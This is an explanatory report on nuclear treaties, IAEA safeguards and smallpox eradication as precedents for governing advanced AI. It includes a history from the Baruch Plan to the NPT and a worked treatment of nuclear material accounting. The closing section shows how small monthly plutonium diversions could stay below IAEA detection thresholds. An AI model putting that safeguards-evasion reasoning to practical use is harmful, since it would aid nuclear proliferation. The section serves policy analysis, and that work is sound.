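# Nuclear Treaties and Smallpox Eradication as Precedents for Governing Advanced AI and Humanlike Robots

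## What were these agreements meant to control, and why compare AI with them?

Nuclear non-proliferation, nuclear arms control and smallpox eradication are international efforts, begun in the decades after the Second World War, against dangers that no country could deal with alone. Non-proliferation keeps more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons that states already have. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the smallpox campaign, which ended the natural spread of a deadly disease and left the virus in two laboratories. Researchers and officials now look to these efforts, and to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, for ways to govern the most capable AI systems. Robots that imitate a person's body or behaviour raise a related question.

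The comparison rests on some real similarities. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that nuclear weapons emerged within a few years in the 1940s, as advanced AI is emerging now, that political leaders describe both as a race, and that scientists close to the work have publicly warned about both. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress that AI, like nuclear physics, chemistry and biology, is "dual-use", meaning that the same technology serves peaceful and harmful ends. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed that many risks from AI are international by nature.

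McNamara reports that critics think the parallel distracts from what is new about AI. AI reaches into most of social life, private companies build it, and a finished system is much easier to copy than a bomb. The usefulness of the comparison therefore depends largely on what a government can find, count and lock up in each case.

### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This happens slowly in a reactor and all at once in a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form (isotope) of uranium that cannot sustain the reaction.

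Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by a mass difference of about one percent. Most plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form at great speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the centre comes out very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine adds so little, engineers link many in a chain.

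Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more. These levels are closer than they look, because a plant that makes 5 percent fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 that a bomb-maker would want to remove. A kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms of 5 percent fuel, or 1.1 kilograms of 90 percent metal. (These figures leave out the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste.) According to *How do countries create nuclear weapons*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a country that can enrich uranium at all can make enough for a weapon within months.

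The legal boundaries are partly a matter of convention. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects civil nuclear programmes, treats uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as directly usable in weapons. But studies have found that uranium enriched above 10 percent could make a practical weapon, according to the appendix on fissile materials in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

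A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but forms inside any reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, operators dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separating one element from another is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs thick shielding and remote-controlled equipment.

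*Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls getting enough fissile material "the most significant technical hurdle" to a bomb. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reaches the same judgement. Weapon design can be comparatively simple. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing two pieces of highly enriched uranium together very fast, though plutonium needs a harder method, in which explosives squeeze a sphere evenly from all sides. Governments cannot withdraw this knowledge, but they can monitor the plants that produce fissile material and weigh their output. The quantities are practical to track, since the IAEA estimates that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form might be enough for one weapon.

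The world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable nuclear material at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group. This included 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. International safeguards covered roughly 8 tonnes of the uranium, less than 1 percent. A larger share of the plutonium, 165 tonnes, was under safeguards or other monitoring. Routine inspection falls mainly on states without nuclear weapons, and most of the uranium belongs to states that have them.

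### Smallpox

Smallpox was a contagious disease caused by the variola virus. It began with fever, then a rash that filled with pus, scabbed and left scars. Some survivors went blind. People caught it mostly through fairly long face-to-face contact, according to *About Smallpox* from the CDC, the US public health agency. The common form killed about 3 in 10 people who fell ill, and a milder strain killed about 1 in 100.

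Doctors did not record smallpox deaths reliably, so the totals are estimates. UN News' *Lessons from 40 year 'victory over smallpox' can be used to combat coronavirus today* gives 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, while *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) gives 400 million. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* reports that about 50 million people a year still caught smallpox in the 1950s.

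A smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796, when the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with a mild animal virus, which he took to be cowpox, protected people against the disease. Governments resolved to use vaccination to eradicate smallpox more than 160 years later, in 1959. Eradication was easier because smallpox infects only humans, so it could not return from an animal population, and because one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

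### Chips, training and model weights

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. During training, a program gives the model some text and compares its prediction of the next word with the real one. The program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the program adjusts the weights to make answers and actions that people or automatic tests rate well more likely. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they often find out what a model can do only by testing it.

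All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces in the training text.

For example, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word-pieces of text would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations under this rule. One specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years, and 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Developers therefore train large models in data centres full of these chips. Only a few companies can make the chips.

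The trained model, however, is a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in this example takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the file can run the model on a handful of chips without repeating the training.

McNamara suggests that governments can track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The parallel is reasonable for the training stage, though a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium because its owner can reuse it. The parallel weakens after training, because someone who copies a model's weights can make any number of further copies while the original stays in place. A thief who takes 25 kilograms of uranium gets only that amount, and the owner can notice the loss.

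### Five different aims

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Proposals for "an NPT for AI" can mean quite different things because the precedents had different aims.

The NPT was meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states agreed to disarm eventually, and the other members agreed not to acquire the bomb. A treaty of this sort begins with some parties already armed, and does not by itself remove any weapons.

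The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT in the 1970s to New START, capped arsenals but left each side with enough weapons to destroy the other. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian.

Abolition goes further by leaving nobody with the weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in the 1990s. A 2017 treaty was meant to do the same for nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

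Smallpox eradication was a health programme, not a disarmament agreement. The campaign had to overcome problems with money, transport and war, but no government gained anything from the disease, so none had a reason to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention covered deliberate use of the virus. The Soviet Union signed that convention and then, as Wasil and colleagues recount, ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 that produced smallpox virus among other agents. The weapons ban was therefore failing during the same years that eradication succeeded. Citing "smallpox" as proof that countries can cooperate is ambiguous unless the writer specifies eradication or the weapons ban.

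Lastly, states have sometimes banned a technology in advance. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and a 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which no army had yet put into regular use. A treaty against building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would be a ban of this kind. The NPT, the arsenal treaties and the smallpox campaign did not have this aim, but such a ban could use their methods, especially inspection.

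### Timeline, 1945 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests the first nuclear bomb and drops two on Japan. |
| 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposes international control of atomic energy. |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA. |
| 1959 | The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, resolves to eradicate smallpox. |
| 1967 | WHO starts its intensified smallpox programme. |
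| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; it enters into force in 1970. |
| 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature. The United States and the Soviet Union sign the first SALT agreements. |
| 1977 | The last natural case of smallpox occurs in Somalia. |
| 1980 | The World Health Assembly declares smallpox eradicated. |
| 1994 | START I, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arsenals, enters into force. |
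| 1997 | The Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force. |
| 2011 | New START enters into force. |
| 2017 | States without nuclear weapons adopt the treaty to prohibit them. |
| 2023 | Russia suspends its part in New START. More than 20 governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. |
| 2026 | New START expires in February and nothing replaces it. WHO inspects the American store of smallpox virus in April and May. |

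McNamara notes that a working global framework against the spread of nuclear weapons took about 25 years to establish. The smallpox campaign was quicker once it had proper backing, and the last natural case came ten years after the intensified programme began.

### Four questions to ask of each agreement

These agreements are hard to rank because their aims differ so much, but the same four questions apply to each: what did it forbid, who could check compliance, what happened to violators, and what did the parties gain? The table gives answers for the main cases, drawn largely from Wasil and colleagues.

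| Agreement | What was forbidden | Who could check | What happened to violators | What the parties gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five members | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Help with civil nuclear energy; a promise of eventual disarmament |
| New START | Deploying long-range nuclear forces above set limits | Each side, by inspections, data exchange and satellites | Talks in a joint commission, then whatever the other side chose to do | A limit on the rival's forces, and knowledge of them |
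| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate; members report on themselves | Consultation between members | A shared renunciation of the weapon |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Inspectors from a dedicated organisation, at short notice if need be | Loss of membership rights; referral to the Security Council | Help with peaceful chemistry; destruction of other members' stocks |
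| Smallpox programme | Nothing during the campaign; afterwards, keeping the virus outside two laboratories | WHO teams | No set penalty | An end to the disease |

Wasil and colleagues place verification first among their lessons, and the contrast between the biological and chemical weapons conventions supports this. Their cases also show that people other than inspectors sometimes exposed the cheating. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections later confirmed the breach. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme. Detection also did not guarantee heavy penalties. The chemical weapons inspectorate's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021 for its continued use of chemical weapons, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria from heavier penalties.

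Members also weigh the drawbacks of being inspected against their gains. When the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it objected that inspectors might learn companies' secrets and that a country determined to cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites.

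## How did a failed plan for atomic control lead to the NPT?

Doubts about inspection go back to the first detailed plan for controlling atomic energy. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep the bomb to itself and called for international control. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The United States then needed a plan to present to the commission.

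### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, supplied its main idea. The consultants worked for about seven weeks.

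In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and concluded unanimously that it would not give security. Peaceful and military programmes use mostly the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. A single gas-diffusion enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. The group doubted that able people would take such dreary work, and pointed out that inspectors cannot search for a factory whose working principle they do not know. If governments went on building these plants, each would also suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

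So the consultants proposed moving the dangerous work from individual nations to a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors and prepare radioactive materials for medicine, under licence and with light inspection.

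The Authority's ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions, and other countries would have plants on their own soil and time to respond. The consultants designed the plan to give warning of an atomic attack, and they accepted that some risk of secret work would remain.

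The plan had a technical flaw. The Authority was to supply national reactors with "denatured" fuel, treated so that it could not be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this period for lessons about AI and similar technologies, notes that such denaturing is not possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation and insisted only that the Authority begin with raw materials. In their closing section, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they admitted that the American monopoly would end in any case, probably within five to twenty years, and that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would still have its plants and a favourable position. Acheson's committee wrote more bluntly in its covering letter that the United States did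 not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority opened.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he revised the plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's best-known addition was guaranteed punishment for violations. The consultants had deliberately left punishment out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters so that no great power could shield itself.

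The Department of Energy's historians treat enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe count others. Baruch returned mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's licence or inspection, and made a survey of Soviet resources one of the opening steps. His plan also let the United States keep its bombs until controls and penalties were working. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had already allowed for this last condition, though people often list it among Baruch's changes.

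Within five days, six governments, including those of Britain and China, had announced their approval, according to Soviet press coverage that the American ambassador in Moscow relayed by telegram (Smith, 1946). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have been the only country that had to disarm, since no other country had atomic bombs.

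Moscow later softened its line on inspection. Drawing on papers from Stalin's archive, the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* how a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

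### Why the plan failed

Critics at the time blamed the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. The survey would also have shown American bombers where to strike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The complaint was fair, but Gromyko's order favored the Soviet Union just as heavily. Because only the United States had the bomb, any order would have left one side exposed for a time.

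A fairer sequence might not have helped, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Holloway reads the later Soviet offer of inspection as an attempt to deny Washington a political advantage. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his either.

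The American record supports that second remark. The army was demobilising fast, and officials relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Many also expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and signed Acheson's covering letter, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

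Secrecy made a bargain harder for both governments. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would give Moscow the bomb if it leaked, although scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while the consultants were still at work. The American government was also hiding how few bombs it had, only 13 at the end of 1947 by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures. They see a deeper problem in that inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union so widely that Stalin would have seen it as a threat to his survival.

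Domestic politics explains the terms of the American offer better than it explains why the offer was rejected. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and Baruch hired friends who knew little about atomic energy. He then made removing the veto his main demand. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, without the Council's permission. Baruch had little room to compromise after telling the public that removing the veto was vital.

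Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. The evidence about Stalin's programme and American reliance on the bomb is the strongest, because both predated the quarrel over Baruch's terms and did not depend on it. A more tactful negotiator could have dropped the veto clause, but both governments would still have wanted a bomb as long as the other might have one.

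### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear plants was out of reach. President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN that December, one that didn't require any country to give up its weapons or plants. Governments with fissile material would give some of it to a new agency, which would pass it on for use in power, medicine and farming. Eisenhower hoped that the donations would also reduce the amount available for bombs.

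Soviet officials objected in 1954 that spreading power reactors would also spread plutonium for bombs. They joined the talks anyway, partly to keep the United States from dominating civil nuclear energy. India and other developing countries resisted strict safeguards, the checks meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and Moscow sided with them for a time. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to make sure that its help was not used for military purposes.

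The agency was much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and it inspected only projects that it assisted or that governments agreed to submit. The large planned store of donated material never came about, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States itself provided reactors and training to many countries. Robichaud counts about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, among them Sweden, Canada and Australia.

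### The Irish resolution and the rival drafts

The NPT's basic exchange came from Ireland, whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first raised the idea at the UN in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and countries without nuclear weapons would not make or acquire them. The resolution did not require anyone to disarm first, so it avoided the argument that had blocked agreement in 1946.

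The need looked more urgent after France tested a bomb in 1960. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret Pentagon study the month before had named eight countries that might acquire them within ten years, including Sweden, India, Japan and West Germany. China, also on that list, tested a bomb in October 1964.

The United States and the Soviet Union proposed separate draft treaties in 1965. They disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States was discussing a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several member countries. The American draft would have allowed such a fleet, but the Soviet draft would have banned it, because the Soviets did not want West Germans to have any access to nuclear weapons. The fleet had lost most of its support by late 1966, and the two sides then agreed on a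 compromise. It barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but did not mention American weapons that stayed under American control in allied countries.

In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts with the article on inspection left blank. Several Western European countries already had a joint nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and wanted to keep it, but Moscow objected that they would be inspecting themselves. The final text required countries to make an inspection agreement with the IAEA but let them do so as a group. Mexico and other countries without the bomb also won firmer promises on civil nuclear help and an article on disarmament, which earlier drafts had mentioned only in the preamble. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

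### Why both superpowers wanted it

The treaty required very little of the United States and the Soviet Union. They kept their arsenals and went on enlarging them, while other members accepted limits and inspection. The treaty helped the Soviet Union keep West Germany from getting a bomb. It gave the United States a reason to refuse allies who asked for weapons, and it reduced the number of independent governments that might start a nuclear war and draw the United States in. Both countries had also watched China build a bomb after receiving Soviet help.

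Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. The timing fits their argument, since in 1946 one side had the bomb and the other feared being left permanently behind, and by 1968 neither had that fear. But Baruch had also asked both powers to give up their own programmes, while the NPT required them to help stop other countries' programmes. That difference could explain much of the agreement even without mutual vulnerability.

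### The main articles of the NPT

**Article I** prohibits the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a country without such weapons to make or acquire them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and a country that first tested a device later does not qualify.

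In **Article II**, all the other countries make a matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The ban covers all nuclear explosives, even those a government says are for peaceful work such as digging canals. However, the article does not define "manufacture", and it does not forbid enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

**Article III** requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Before the treaty, a country might have one reactor under inspection and another that was not. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspection of their own plants, although the United States offered in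 1967 to open its civilian ones.

**Article IV** recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. These terms were offered partly in return for Article II. They also let a member build a plant capable of making bomb material, provided it is inspected. The consultants of 1946 had proposed international ownership of such plants because they did not trust inspection to control them.

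**Article VI** obliges every member to negotiate "in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general disarmament. It sets no deadline and names no specific weapons, which many countries without nuclear weapons came to resent.

**Article X** lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other members and to the Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which members would either extend it for fixed periods or make it permanent. They made it permanent in 1995.

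The treaty contains no list of punishments, and the veto that Baruch tried to remove still applies when a violation reaches the Security Council.

The treaty also had large gaps in membership at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out in the early years. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He describes how governments later strengthened it with export controls, alliances and tougher inspection, and concludes that weak first rules on AI need not cause despair.

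### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's history ends in 1951, long before the NPT. Their main finding is that a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up, which is more encouraging than the failed vote suggests. They think this was possible because the technology was new and spectacular and many people felt that ordinary politics had failed. If AI produced similar conditions, officials might take up proposals that look naive today.

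Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that such support can disappear quickly. Baruch's team backed international control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States, and gave it up when the Soviet Union refused them. Advocates will probably need the help of hard-headed people like these, but should not assume they are committed to the cause. Scientists can shape a plan, as Oppenheimer did, if they have political skill as well as expertise. In 1946 American physicists spent much of their effort on a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the country's own atomic programme, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe add that even proposing cooperation is risky, because talks can expose secrets, offend allies and raise public hopes that a government then disappoints.

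They admit that all this is roughly one observation, or "n=1" in statistical terms, and that one large shock could have changed the result. One historian they mention speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They therefore advise readers to study how officials reasoned and reacted, and to put less weight on the plan's failure.

Zaidi and Dafoe study a single case, which is enough to show that a radical plan can become official policy, but not that better policymaking would also have failed, since that depends on events that never took place. Their account of Soviet decisions is also less certain than their account of American ones, because they had far less historical work to draw on.

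## How are nuclear materials counted and inspected?

The NPT depends on inspectors, whom the consultants of 1946 had doubted, and their work is largely auditing. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the figures with what they find. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the evidence into three streams: what a government reports, what inspectors collect, and outside information such as news reports or tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three about once a year for each country, so a false declaration can escape notice only if it agrees with evidence that the government did not supply.

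### What a country has to declare

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular plants and materials. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states each offer the IAEA a list of plants, and it selects some to inspect. These states can also withdraw material from inspection. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that the material it had checked in the five states was still in peaceful use or that they had withdrawn it as their agreements allow.

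A comprehensive agreement has some gaps too. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it leaves out mines and ore mills. A government may also remove material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, mainly submarine reactors, if it first agrees on an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to make explosives with the material. This exemption matters because some submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union told the IAEA's governing board that talks were continuing with countries that plan nuclear-powered navies.

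The government first sends the IAEA the design of each plant, which shows where material enters, is kept and leaves. It then reports changes in the stock and periodically sends a complete list of what the plant holds. Krawec writes that this list gives the type of material, its quantity, its exact location and its form, such as pellets, powder or gas. The IAEA keeps the declarations confidential.

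### Measuring, sealing and visiting

For accounting purposes, each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". The operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area and periodically takes inventory of what is inside. This is fairly easy in a power reactor, because the fuel comes in large metal assemblies with serial numbers, which an inspector can count. It is harder in enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants, which handle gas, liquid or powder in bulk. There the operator has to estimate the quantity from weights, volumes and chemical samples, each with some error.

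Inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports the government sent. They then pick items at random and check them by weighing containers or using detectors that pick up the radiation particular to uranium and plutonium. For more exact results, they send small samples to a laboratory. A random check can't prove that every container is genuine, but checking more of them makes it less likely that a given number of fakes will escape notice.

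Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If an inspector measures a container and seals it, an intact seal at the next visit is evidence that nobody has opened it. Cameras record movements around fuel ponds and other places where someone could remove material. They work best in a plant designed with room for them. In *Viewpoint*, Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, urges companies to plan for inspection from the start because changing a finished plant is expensive.

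The agreements allow several kinds of inspection. Inspectors make "ad hoc" inspections to check a country's first declaration, then "routine" inspections at agreed points in declared plants. If the IAEA decides that the government's information and the routine inspections are not enough, it can ask for a "special" inspection, with access to more places. It has very rarely done so. A special inspection publicly signals distrust, and the government can still keep the inspectors out, though the IAEA may then report it to the Security Council.

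The standard agreement also protects the country under inspection. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of critical lecture slides, quotes its requirement that safeguards "avoid hampering the economic and technological development of the State". Inspectors must not interfere unduly in the running of a plant, and they must protect commercial secrets. The slides connect these limits with the IAEA's other job of promoting nuclear energy. Inspecting an industry while promoting it is a conflict of interest, but countries with large nuclear industries probably would not have accepted inspection without such limits.

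### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA bases the size of the loss it should be able to detect on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make one bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 1.5 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent.

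These quantities allow for some waste in manufacture, but critics consider them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designers needed less. The standard also applies to each material balance area separately, so someone could take less than a significant quantity from each of several areas and still collect enough for a bomb.

Detection must also come early enough for other governments to act. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, because a prepared bomb-maker could turn either into weapon parts within weeks. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, which someone would have to reprocess first, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

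These are targets for planning inspections, and inspectors need access to meet them. The IAEA (2026) reports that in July 2025, after military attacks had interrupted its inspections in Iran, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

### Material unaccounted for

At the end of an accounting period, the operator of a bulk plant compares the stock that the records predict with the stock that is actually there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

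MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,940 and finds 530 at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 530 = 30 kilograms. That would be nearly enough for four bombs, but it does not show that anyone stole plutonium. The scales and chemical tests may have been slightly off, or plutonium may have stuck to the equipment. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kilograms had built up inside the equipment by 1994.

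Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a gap is too large to be a measurement error. Take a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the planned capacity of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, and suppose that the measurements over the whole year have an uncertainty of 1 percent. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap when nothing is missing, is then

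0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA does not want to accuse an honest operator very often. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it should raise the alarm only when the MUF is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 132 kilograms. (In a normal distribution, the bell curve that measurement errors tend to follow, 5 percent of results lie above that point.) But a real loss of 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 percent sure of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

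(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is enough for about 33 bombs. A thief who took one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

More frequent accounting helps to some extent. A monthly balance covers about 667 kilograms, so with the same 1 percent uncertainty, the standard error falls below 7 kilograms and the loss that inspectors could reliably detect falls to about 22 kilograms. However, the best figures come from a full stocktaking, which usually requires stopping the plant and cleaning it out. Operators do this about once a year, so monthly figures rely partly on estimates of what is in the pipes and tanks.

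Twelve tests a year also give more chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of one, a plant where nothing has been stolen would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A thief could take 700 grams a month, far too little to detect in any monthly balance, and have enough for a bomb within a year. Adding up the monthly balances may not reveal the theft, because a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every time and its errors accumulate.

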